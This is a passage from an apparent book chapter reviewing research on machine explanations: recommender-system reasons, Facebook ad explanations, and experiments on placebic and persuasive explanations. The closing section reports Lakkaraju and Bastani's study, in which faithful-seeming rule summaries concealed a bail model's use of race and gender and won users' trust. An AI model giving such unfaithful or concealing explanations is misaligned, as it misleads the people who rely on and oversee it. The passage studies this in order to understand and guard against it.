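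Hurst's step generator looks for such breaks and splits the range of integration where it finds one. Users who do part of the work themselves can still get a wrong answer. In 2015, a reader took an antiderivative from the site, evaluated it at both ends of an interval and got a different value from the site's definite integral. The reader's separate numerical calculation agreed with the definite integral.

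Students usually learn to differentiate before they learn to integrate, so they can check an antiderivative they could not have found themselves. Checking every line of a long solution is more work, and a correct final answer does not guarantee that the lines above it are correct. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) compared a system that searches for a valid sequence of integration steps with SymPy and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The language model typically made sign and arithmetic errors, whereas SymPy more often found no solution at all. The researchers marked the language model only on its final answers, so some of the answers they counted as correct may have come with invalid steps.

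Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, consider guaranteed exactness the main attraction of computer algebra and doubt that users would give it up for a model that is usually right. They found that most researchers instead use machine learning to make choices inside an exact algorithm, such as the order in which to take the variables when dividing a space into regions. In a small example, one order produces 13 regions and the other 89, but both divisions are valid. A user who only wants a correct result does not need to know why the model chose one order over the other.

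The substitution works only for questions about the answer at hand. Chartoff and McNally's *Step-by-step and more* reasonably presents the steps as a response to the question "How do you know the answer is correct". It also suggests that a teacher might want students to understand a basic algorithm "well enough to trust a computer to do the rest". That makes sense if the computer uses the same algorithm, as it may for simple statistics. But for integrals, the steps are no better a guide to the Risch code's next answer than RIETO's arguments were to the next lathe plan. That code was not always reliable. When Lichtblau started work on Mathematica's definite integration, it accounted for more than a quarter of the open bugs in the program's core.

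## Reasons given by recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, books, songs or other items to each user. A user can fully check a film recommendation only by watching the film, so these systems often attach a reason to help the user decide. In early systems, this reason could come straight from the calculation. Many later systems make better predictions using methods that yield no readable reason, so their designers have to find one elsewhere.

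### Predictions from other people's ratings

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from other people's opinions, and needs no information about the items. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied it to Usenet, a collection of more than 8,000 online discussion groups with too many messages for anyone to read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted their ratings of new articles on the assumption that people who had agreed before would probably agree again.

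In the worked example, the system has to predict how Ken will rate article 6. These are the ratings so far, without article 3, which Ken has not rated either:

| Article | Ken | Lee | Meg | Nan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | – | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 6 | ? | 2 | 5 | – |

The system first compares Ken with each of the other readers, his *neighbours*, on the articles both have rated. Each neighbour's weight is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which lies between −1 and +1. Meg's weight is +1 because her ratings rise and fall with Ken's, though they share only two articles. Nan's is 0, and Lee's is −0.8 because Lee tends to like what Ken dislikes.

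The prediction starts from Ken's own mean and adds the weighted deviations of the neighbours who have rated the article:

predicted rating = Ken's mean + [sum of weight × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean)] ÷ [sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs]

Everyone's mean rating is 3 on the articles they share with Ken. Meg's rating of 5 for article 6 is two points above her mean, and Lee's rating of 2 is one point below his, so Ken's predicted rating is 3 + [1 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1)] ÷ 1.8, or about 4.56. Nan has not rated article 6, but her rating would not have changed the prediction because her weight is 0.

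The formula uses deviations because some people rate more generously than others. Suppose one reader only gives scores from 3 to 5, and another with the same tastes only gives scores from 1 to 3. A 5 from the generous reader then leads to a prediction of 3 for the strict one.

A designer can take an explanation directly from this calculation: "Meg, who usually agrees with you, gave this article 5." The sentence omits part of the calculation but represents it faithfully, since Meg's rating accounts for most of the rise in Ken's predicted score above his mean. GroupLens itself showed readers only the predicted score, as a number, a letter grade or a bar. Readers could rate articles under pseudonyms.

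A plain list of the neighbours' ratings could mislead Ken about how the system reached its prediction. Lee's 2 raised the prediction because Ken tends to like what Lee dislikes, but Ken, seeing a 5 and a 2, would assume that the 2 had lowered it. If Lee had given the article 5, the prediction would have fallen to about 3.2. The list is a fair account only if it also shows who tends to disagree with Ken, or if the system uses only neighbours with similar tastes.

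Another version of collaborative filtering compares items instead of people. It might divide the number of users who watched both of two films by the number who watched at least one. If 60 people watched both and 100 watched at least one, the similarity is 0.6. When a system recommends a film because it is the most similar to film X in the user's history, "because you watched X" reports a step the system took. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" as an example of an explanation that exposes the data behind a recommendation.

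### Learned factors

More accurate recommendation methods make "because you watched X" harder to defend. *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, by Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, describes two of these methods. One is *matrix factorization*, in which the system learns a short list of numbers, or vector, for each user and each film. It adjusts these numbers until the products of the vectors come as close as possible to the known ratings. To score a new film for a user, it multiplies each number in the user's vector by the corresponding number in the film's vector and adds the results.

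With two numbers each, a user might have the vector (3, 1) and a film (1, 2), giving a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. A programmer could print this sum as an accurate execution trace. But the numbers, called *latent factors*, come from patterns in the ratings, and nobody has assigned them a meaning such as "likes comedies".

The factors need not even have a stable meaning. Turning both vectors by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83) and (−0.71, 2.12). The score is still 5, but the first factor now contributes −1 instead of 3, and the second contributes 6 instead of 2. Turning all the system's vectors in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged, so training could just as well have produced either version. An explanation based on the first factor would count that factor in the film's favour in one version and against the film in the other.

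The other method, a variational autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a user's viewing record into a small set of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the record from them. It recommends films that score highly in the reconstruction. Shmaryahu and her co-authors think most latent variables are unlikely to have a structure people could easily understand, and deep networks may contain thousands of them.

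In matrix factorization, film X affects the user's vector during training, but so does everything else the user has rated. The recommended film's vector depends on the ratings of everyone who has seen it. The system scores the recommended film by multiplying these two vectors, without looking up X. X may still have been important. One way to check is to remove X from the user's history, retrain the model and see whether it still recommends the same film, but doing this for every recommendation would take a lot of computation.

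### Adding a reason when a simpler method agrees

Shmaryahu and colleagues took a cheaper route, which works with any recommender:

1. The complex recommender chooses a film.
2. Six simple recommenders score the same film for the same user. One looks for actors, directors and genres shared with a film the user liked, another for films watched by the same people, and another just for popularity.
3. If a simple recommender's score is above a threshold set by hand, the system treats its reason as applicable.
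4. The system shows one of the applicable reasons.

In their experiment, the system made the final choice of explanation at random. Two users with identical histories could therefore be recommended the same film with different reasons, one seeing "the same actor played in both movies" and the other "many people who like that movie also like this one", although the complex recommender did the same calculation for both. The researchers state that such reasons are not transparent.

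This is Wick and Thompson's reconstruction with the loosest possible coupling, since the simple recommenders receive none of the complex one's intermediate steps. Its advantage over a free search for a plausible story is that a simple recommender can disagree with the complex one. At least one of the five personalized methods agreed with the complex recommenders on 65 percent of the films. This figure, which the paper calls "fidelity", measures how often a reason was available, not how accurately the reason reflected the complex model.

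Agreement between two recommendation methods mattered more than the explanation. The researchers asked 207 people, mostly engineering students, to rate recommended films from 1 to 5. When the system showed a reason based on actors, director or genre shared with one film the participant liked, the average rating was 4.41. When that reason applied but was not shown, the average was 4.40. For the reason based on other people's viewing, the averages were 4.04 when it was shown and 4.27 when it was not. Films for which no reason applied averaged 3.55. Some of these groups were small, but the most likely interpretation is that films recommended by two different methods are better recommendations, whether or not the user sees a reason.

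The participants had little interest in the mechanism. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they wanted explanations to be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was a full explanation of how the recommender worked. When they had to click to see a reason, they did so for at most 24 percent of recommendations. They also rated an empty explanation, "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you", about as highly as most real ones.

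These preferences make sense when a mistake wastes only one evening. But the false explanation can still cause trouble when the user acts on it. Suppose a child has used a parent's account, and the parent now gets a cartoon "because you liked" another cartoon. The parent deletes the earlier cartoon from the history. If the system simply compared the two films, the recommendation should disappear. If a complex model produced it from the whole history, it may stay, and the parent won't know what else to delete.

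### Which explanations make people want the film

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared how well different explanations persuaded users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. They showed 78 users 21 explanation interfaces and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see a film recommended with each one.

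A bar chart that sorted the ratings of the user's neighbours into good, neutral and bad had the highest average, 5.25. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's ratings in the past averaged 5.19. The two versions that gave no explanation averaged about 4.5. Several explanations scored lower than that, including a complex graph of the neighbours' ratings and their similarity to the user (4.36), a recommendation by film critics (4.21) and the film's average rating among all users (3.94).

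The bar chart and the complex graph used the same neighbours. The graph was closer to the prediction formula because it included similarity, which determines how much each neighbour counts, but people found it less persuasive than no explanation. The statement about past accuracy did not describe how the system had chosen the film, but it was relevant evidence, and arguably better than the graph for someone who only wanted to know whether to trust the prediction.

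A high score in this experiment meant people wanted to see the film, not that they would enjoy it. In a second experiment, Herlocker and his co-authors tested whether explanations improved users' decisions, but the results were inconclusive. Even so, 86 percent of the users who answered a survey wanted explanations added to the site.

### Asking again after the user has tried the item

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a different test in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), based on how well an explanation lets users predict their own later opinion of an item. The user rates the item from the explanation alone, tries it, and then rates it again. They considered an explanation better when the two ratings were closer.

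They tried this with 34 people and LIBRA, a book recommender that combined collaborative filtering with an analysis of the books' descriptions. The participants could not read whole books during the experiment, so they read about them on Amazon instead. Bilgic and Mooney compared three styles of explanation:

- The *neighbour* style showed a chart of similar users' ratings, much like Herlocker's winner.
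- The *keyword* style listed words in the book's description that matched the user's interests.
- The *influence* style listed the user's own earlier ratings that had most affected the recommendation.

With the neighbour style, people overestimated how much they would like the book by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. With the keyword and influence styles, the average error was close to zero. Individual predictions were still poor, since the ratings before and after were weakly correlated for those two styles and essentially uncorrelated for the neighbour style.

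Collaborative filtering tends to recommend books that a user's neighbours rated highly, so charts of the neighbours' ratings nearly always look good. Such a chart can be accurate and still do little to help the user tell a book they will love from one they will merely tolerate. The influence style of explanation, which comes from testing how much each of the user's earlier ratings affected the recommendation, did not produce the same inflated expectations.

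A chart that persuaded people to buy books they later regretted would have scored well in Herlocker's first experiment, but the regret lowered its score in the one by Bilgic and Mooney. They argued that helping users decide well mattered more in the long run than promoting items, partly because users who are happy with their choices will come to trust the system.

Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, found a similar gap with music. They showed 237 people recommendations with explanations such as "X, Y and 2 friends like this". The explanations somewhat influenced how likely people thought they were to check out an artist, but that likelihood correlated only weakly with the rating they gave after listening.

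### Seven aims

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can have:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the recommender arrives at its suggestions |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the recommender's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the recommender |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
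| Persuasiveness | Get users to try the item or buy it |
| Efficiency | Speed up users' decisions |
| Satisfaction | Make the recommender easier or more pleasant to use |

Only transparency requires, by definition, that an explanation reflect how the system chose its recommendation, although scrutability often requires this too, because users who want to correct the system need to know what it relied on. The explanation "It is a funny comedy" can be effective without being transparent, because it can help someone decide whether to watch a film even if the system chose the film by collaborative filtering and has no record of its genre.

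Some of the aims conflict. A persuasive explanation can lead people to buy things they won't like. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the method they see. An explanation that describes more features may help users decide but takes longer to read. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore want designers to choose their main aims before designing or testing an explanation.

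They investigated one of these conflicts, between effectiveness and satisfaction, in four experiments with 33 to 48 participants each. A baseline explanation gave only general information, such as whether a film was in a list of the most popular. A second kind described features of the item, and a third described the features the participant had named as important. The researchers chose the items at random, without a recommender, to test explanations of bad items as well as good ones. The explanations therefore could not reveal how a recommender had chosen the items, but the experiments could still measure whether they helped.

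The result was clearest for digital cameras. Participants preferred personalized explanations to ones that always gave type, brand and price, rating them 3.27 against 2.38 on a seven-point scale. But after reading reviews, they changed their opinion of the camera by an average of 1.88 points with the personalized explanations, compared with 1.14 with the others. They declined to rate the camera only 1.6 percent of the time with the personalized explanations, against 16.7 percent with the fixed features, so the personalized text helped almost everyone form an opinion, though often an inaccurate one.

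In the last experiment, participants watched short films, including *The Wrong Trousers* and *Mr. Bean's Christmas*, instead of reading reviews. This time the baseline had the smallest average error, 1.09 points, against 1.78 for unpersonalized features and 1.69 for personalized ones. Participants were also least satisfied with it, and in 28.9 percent of cases they felt unable to rate the film before watching. The error calculation excluded those cases, and many of the remaining ratings were in the middle of the scale, where a large error is impossible. An explanation can therefore score well on a measure of good decisions because it leaves people undecided.

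Personalization did not increase satisfaction in this experiment, probably because participants' favourite feature was often the actors, and few people recognize the actors in short films. One participant said that the text "could easily belong to a totally different movie".

### Describing a recommendation and justifying it

A designer who cares mainly about effectiveness or satisfaction need not base explanations on the recommender's calculation. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) explains film recommendations through tags, short labels that users attach to films. The method estimates how well a tag describes the film and how much the user likes that tag. A fan of "surreal" films would see that the recommended film is strongly surreal, whether or not the tag contributed to the recommendation.

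Vig and colleagues distinguish *descriptions*, which reveal the mechanism that produced the recommendation, from *justifications*, which give the user a conceptual model that may differ from that mechanism. A system might choose a book by comparing buyers' histories and justify the choice by pointing out that the user likes the author. Swartout drew a similar distinction for expert systems, but his XPLAIN justified a step with the medical facts from which it had derived that step. A recommender's justification may have no connection to the recommendation except that both concern the same item.

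Justifications may be preferable for understandable reasons. The algorithm may be hard to explain, the company may want to keep it secret, and designers have more freedom when the explanation doesn't have to follow the algorithm. Secrecy is the least comfortable reason because it benefits the company and not the user. The freedom can be good for users if they know what kind of explanation they are getting. A user can check "You may like this because it is surreal" by watching the film, but usually can't check "We recommended this because it is surreal", since that is a claim about the system.

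Vig's *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* also describes Movie Tuner, a companion to the tag-based explanations that lets users give feedback on a recommended film through its tags. This feedback has to change what the system does next, so a justification with no link to the recommender would not be enough.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advert

Advertising is a harder case because the user may want to know what a company has inferred about them, not just whether to buy something. Facebook offered an explanation under the heading "Why am I seeing this?", which usually described the advertiser's choice to reach people with a certain interest.

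Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these descriptions in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They bought adverts on Facebook and compared the targeting criteria they had set with the explanations that recipients saw. They also collected adverts and explanations from volunteers through a browser extension. They concluded that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

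Facebook's explanations were incomplete because, apart from basic details such as age and location, they named at most one of the interests or other attributes an advertiser had selected. When an advertiser combined several attributes of the same kind, Facebook tended to show the one shared by the most people. If an advertiser selected people interested in both football and a rare disease, the explanation would typically mention only football. That explanation would be true but would omit the most informative part, like the account of the loan refusal that left out the postcode.

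The explanations were sometimes misleading because they suggested that the advertiser might have used criteria, such as an age range or a location, that it had never specified. The researchers also pointed out that a dishonest advertiser could exploit the one-attribute rule by adding a very common attribute to a sensitive one. This would keep the sensitive attribute out of the explanation without much changing who received the advert.

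Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria would have explained only who was eligible to see the advert, because Facebook's auction and predictions then determined which of those people saw it. The audit succeeded because the researchers controlled one of the inputs and could compare it with the explanation. A user who saw only the explanation could not have noticed what was missing. A platform legally obliged to give its reasons could therefore appear to comply by providing a readable and partly true sentence.

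### Reasons written by language models

Instead of using a template, a developer can now give a large language model the user's history and the recommended film and ask it to explain the recommendation. Alan Said's *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed this approach. Its search of computing publications from November 2022 to November 2024 returned 232 articles, but only six directly addressed the use of such models to explain recommendations, so there was little evidence about a technique that was already easy to build into a product.

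The model's text can be faithful only to the information the model receives. If the developer supplies the neighbours' ratings and weights from a system like GroupLens, the model can turn them into readable prose, and a programmer can check each statement against the numbers. If the model receives only the user's history and the recommended film, it can at best write a good justification. This may point out a theme shared by two films that no simple recommender would have found, which may be just what the user wants to know, but the input doesn't show whether that theme affected the recommendation.

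Language models also weaken the one safeguard in Shmaryahu's method, which is that a simple recommender gives no reason when its score is too low. This happened for about a third of the films, and those films were on average worse recommendations. When asked why someone would enjoy a film, a language model can usually give a fluent answer, whatever the film. A developer could test for this by including films that the recommender had ranked last. If users find the reasons for those films just as convincing, the reasons are not helping them choose.

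## Experiments on whether explanations inform users or persuade them

An experimenter has to include some bad advice to find out whether an explanation informs users or merely persuades them. Several of the best-known experiments on explanations included none, because they were designed to measure something else.

Some experiments measured satisfaction, meaning how much users liked a system or its explanations, usually with a questionnaire. Others measured acceptance, for instance by counting how often users followed the system's advice. Appropriate reliance takes more work to measure, because the experimenter has to know which advice was right and count how often users accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

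Acceptance of advice can differ greatly from appropriate reliance on it. In an invented example, a program gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 70. Users who reject the advice do the opposite, so they decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
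|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 9 | 58 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 63 | 27 | 90 | 66 |
| Informative | 60 | 6 | 66 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 58 to 90. Users accept 14 more pieces of right advice and 18 more of wrong advice, so they make four fewer correct decisions. The informative explanation raises acceptance much less but produces 14 more correct decisions than no explanation, though an experimenter who counted only acceptance would choose the persuasive one.

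Persuasion can also improve decisions if the program is accurate enough. If the program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and users accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the persuasive explanation leads them to accept 18 more pieces of right advice and only six more pieces of wrong advice. At these rates, persuasion helps on balance once the program is right more than three quarters of the time. A designer who believes a program is that accurate has a respectable reason to write persuasive explanations, but they will persuade users just as effectively if the designer is mistaken.

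### What doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. This is probably the survey that MYCIN's builders cited as evidence that doctors wanted explanations, although they gave the number of physicians as 200. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors affiliated with the university, and were 41 percent of those mailed the questionnaire.

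The physicians rated 15 possible demands on such a program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, with 1.14. The demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and only the demand that such programs become the standard for acceptable medical practice scored lower, at −0.80.

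The survey's two statements about accuracy both required that the program *never* make a mistake, and no statement described a program that was right as often as a specialist. The survey therefore shows that doctors valued explanations above infallibility, which they would not expect of a colleague either, but not that they valued explanations above accuracy in general. Teach and Shortliffe similarly advised designers that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and was easy to work with.

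The doctors became more demanding after learning more about computers. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and the average score across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the demands kept the same order of importance. The number of medical uses of computers that the doctors found acceptable hardly changed.

Most respondents had some connection with Stanford or had chosen to attend a course there. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey, but they conceded in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty.

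They recommended that a program justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. A program could meet this standard without showing its actual steps. The physicians gave some support to the idea that a program should simulate their own thought processes, but it ranked only seventh, with an average of 0.64.

### Justifications that changed auditors' minds

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations changed what professionals believed. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which provided three kinds of explanation: traces, justifications and accounts of strategy.

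Suppose such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover unpaid bills. A trace might show that it applied the rule "if overdue bills have grown faster than sales, the reserve is too small." A justification might add that customers are less likely to pay a bill the longer it goes unpaid. An account of strategy would explain why the system checked overdue bills first.

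The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and the justifications changed their beliefs the most. An experiment with 260 students and a simulated system for choosing manufacturing processes had similar results. The students' opinions of that system, including how easy they thought it was to use, depended heavily on whether it gave justifications, even though the justifications did not affect how easy it actually was to use.

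Ye and Johnson measured acceptance and found that auditors moved towards the system's view. The experiment did not separate right conclusions from wrong ones, so it does not establish whether the auditors should have moved. Separating them would have been hard, since Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field in which nobody can readily verify whether a decision was correct.

It makes sense that justifications were the most convincing, because an auditor who sees only a rule still has to decide whether to believe it, and a justification gives a reason to. But of all the kinds of explanation, justifications also depend least on what the program did. If the system had reached its conclusion through a faulty rule about the company's size, the remark about late payers would still be true and just as convincing.

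Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree that something is true after considering an explanation of why it might be. This *explanation effect* is another reason for caution, because people can find explanations for false conclusions too. To follow the remark about late payers, an auditor has to imagine that the reserve is too small, and may then notice other facts that fit. RIETO's comparison of the arguments for two cutting speeds might reduce this effect, because the user has to consider both sides.

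### Experts, novices and better performance

A later experiment used a fully working system and a larger group of professionals. In it, 64 partners and managers and 82 less senior staff, all insolvency specialists, had to make a complex judgment with the system's help. While they entered information, the system offered explanations of how it would relate one clue to another, and it offered others after making its recommendation.

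Participants were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. The junior staff made more use of the explanations offered during data entry, whereas the senior professionals preferred those offered after the recommendation. The more of these later explanations the senior professionals read, the more closely they followed the system. The explanations may have convinced them, but participants chose what to read, so those already inclined to agree may have read more. As in the auditing experiment, the main result was about whether participants accepted the system's advice.

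*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) reports an experiment on group decisions in which experts were more critical than novices and less likely to let a knowledge-based system persuade them. The two results are compatible, since experts may begin with more doubts and still give them up as they read the explanations.

Other experiments measured how well people performed, which is a closer measure of appropriate reliance. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reported that people who used explanations more often also solved problems better. It also reported some evidence that this relationship was stronger for problems that required the user and the system to cooperate. However, better problem solvers may have been more curious about the explanations.

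Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments published up to then, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that suitably designed explanations had improved performance and learning, and had given users a better opinion of the system. Their review is the best evidence from the period that explanations can inform users, but its conclusion does not apply to every design. In an experiment with 67 accounting students, those who practised with an expert system did worse on a later test of their knowledge than those who practised with a non-automated aid, whether or not the system had given them explanations.

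Gregor and Benbasat also found that users turn to explanations when the advice looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the work. They don't use explanations if doing so takes too much effort. The first reason matters most for appropriate reliance. When advice looks wrong, either the user or the program has made a mistake, and a good explanation would help the user find out which. An explanation designed only to persuade would lead the user to accept the advice even when the program was wrong.

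### Reasons with nothing in them

In the 1970s, some psychologists suspected that people often respond to the form of a reason without taking in its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter at a copying machine in a City University of New York library asked 120 people who were about to start copying if he or she could go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, and to others added either "because I have to make copies" or "because I'm in a rush".

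Everyone who uses a copier has to make copies, so the researchers called that reason "placebic", after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. A *placebic explanation* has the form of a reason but gives no information about the decision.

The experimenter also mentioned having either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. These are the numbers of people who agreed:

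| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people start to pay attention when a request will inconvenience them.

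The famous half of this result, that empty reasons work for small favours, depends on 14 people agreeing instead of nine. Gelman, a statistician, calculated the uncertainty in a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much the figure might vary by chance) of 14 points. That is just over the usual threshold for statistical significance. Showing that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones requires comparing the two effects. They also differ by 33 points, but with a standard error of 19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 percent, an increase of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11.

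Another weakness of the design was that a man who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions and a woman who did not know it ran the rest. People agreed more often when the woman asked, though this did not change the pattern across the three requests.

Attempts to repeat the experiment gave little support to the idea that any reason will do. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more experiments at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. The next two experiments, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result either. However, Folkes changed the conditions and the wording, so these were only partial replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful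 and sometimes not.

Popular accounts of the experiment usually leave out the large favours. Gelman quotes a 2024 news story that presented "because" as a word that could make anyone 50 percent more influential. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that people may not examine a reason when little depends on it. It also measured only acceptance, and a decision to let a stranger go first can't be correct or incorrect in the way a diagnosis can.

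### Empty explanations in an app

Four decades later, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if that did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

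The participants were in three groups of ten. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third received what the researchers called real explanations, which described how the algorithm used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values and how certain the system was of its recommendation.

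On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions about trust, the two groups given explanations had the same median. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, although those explanations contained no information about how it worked.

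Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The four in the placebic group said they had given the algorithm's recommendation more weight than the mother's tastes because they wanted the best result for her. The placebic text gave only an empty reason for the recommendation, that the algorithm had calculated it, but it also claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result, and that claim may have persuaded them.

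The study used its questionnaire to measure satisfaction and trust, and the choice of lunch to measure acceptance. It could not measure appropriate reliance, because the salad was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for this mother. Each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results and warned that these might not apply to riskier decisions.

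The app was a mock-up that contained no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations it had not carried out. They gave more detail than the placebic explanations but were no more faithful. The participants could not have discovered this.

Even so, the researchers are right that future experiments should include a placebic explanation, just as a drug trial includes a placebo. Comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot show whether users responded to the explanation's content.

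Empty or false explanations can also reduce acceptance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI system's predictions and asked them to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw *bogus explanations*, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the system had made its prediction, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, which people probably trust more when judging a pop song than when judging a nutrition plan.

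### Watching a website work

A program can also impress users by showing that it is busy. Buell and Norton (2011) studied this in *The Labor Illusion*, using imitation travel and dating websites. While waiting for flight results, some users saw a changing list of the airline sites the program was supposedly searching and the fares it had found. Others saw only a progress bar. Every user received the same results, which the researchers had prepared in advance.

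In the first experiment, 266 people rated the value of the service on a seven-point scale, based on its quality and on whether they would use it and pay for it. Those who had watched the search gave it an average of 5.36, compared with 4.96 from those who had seen only the progress bar.

In the second, 118 people tried two travel sites, one of which gave results immediately, and then chose between them. When the slower site showed its work, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 percent after a minute.

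Buell and Norton's third experiment tested whether the display simply informed users of how much work the site was doing. Some people saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with a progress bar, while others watched the search as it happened. The first group thought the program had searched 53 sites on average, and the second group thought it had searched only 28. Yet the people who watched the search rated the service higher (5.13 against 4.49), felt that the website had put in more effort, and were more grateful to the company. So the ratings depended less on how many sites people thought the program had searched than on their impression of its effort.

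In a fourth experiment, some users were told that the program had searched three sites, and others that it had searched 36. Showing the search raised the ratings overall, but the number of sites had no significant effect.

The display lowered ratings when the result was visibly poor. In the last experiment, 280 people used a dating site that claimed to have found their "perfect match" and showed them a profile with a photograph. When the photograph was attractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds gave it the highest ratings in the experiment. When it was unattractive, those who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, compared with 3.24 from people who received the same match immediately.

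All five experiments measured satisfaction, or what people said they would choose, and none measured whether users could tell a good search from a bad one. The dating experiment suggests that a display of effort does not stop people from recognizing a bad result when they can judge it for themselves. People can judge a match from a photograph, but they cannot tell from a list of flights whether the site missed a cheaper one.

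### Explanations that hid race and gender

In most of these experiments, nobody could establish whether the users should have trusted the system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) dealt with this in *How do I fool you?* by building a model that people would reject if they saw how it worked.

The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime before trial, to help judges decide on bail. Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 facts recorded about each defendant in a set of real court data, and asked which ones such a model should use. The students were most opposed to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had previously failed to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It was right about 83 percent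 of the time.

Next, they produced three explanations, each a set of if–then rules that imitated the model and matched its predictions in 97 to 99 percent of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

| What the students saw | Said they would trust the model |
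|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| An explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

An explanation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still cite facts the model doesn't use, because many facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which two numbers, *x* and *y*, are equal for every person in the data. The model predicts "risky" if *y* is at least zero, and the explanation gives the rule as "risky if *x* is at least zero". The two agree in every case, although the model never uses *x*. If *y* stands for race and *x* for something acceptable, the explanation hides the use of race, which the students objected to.

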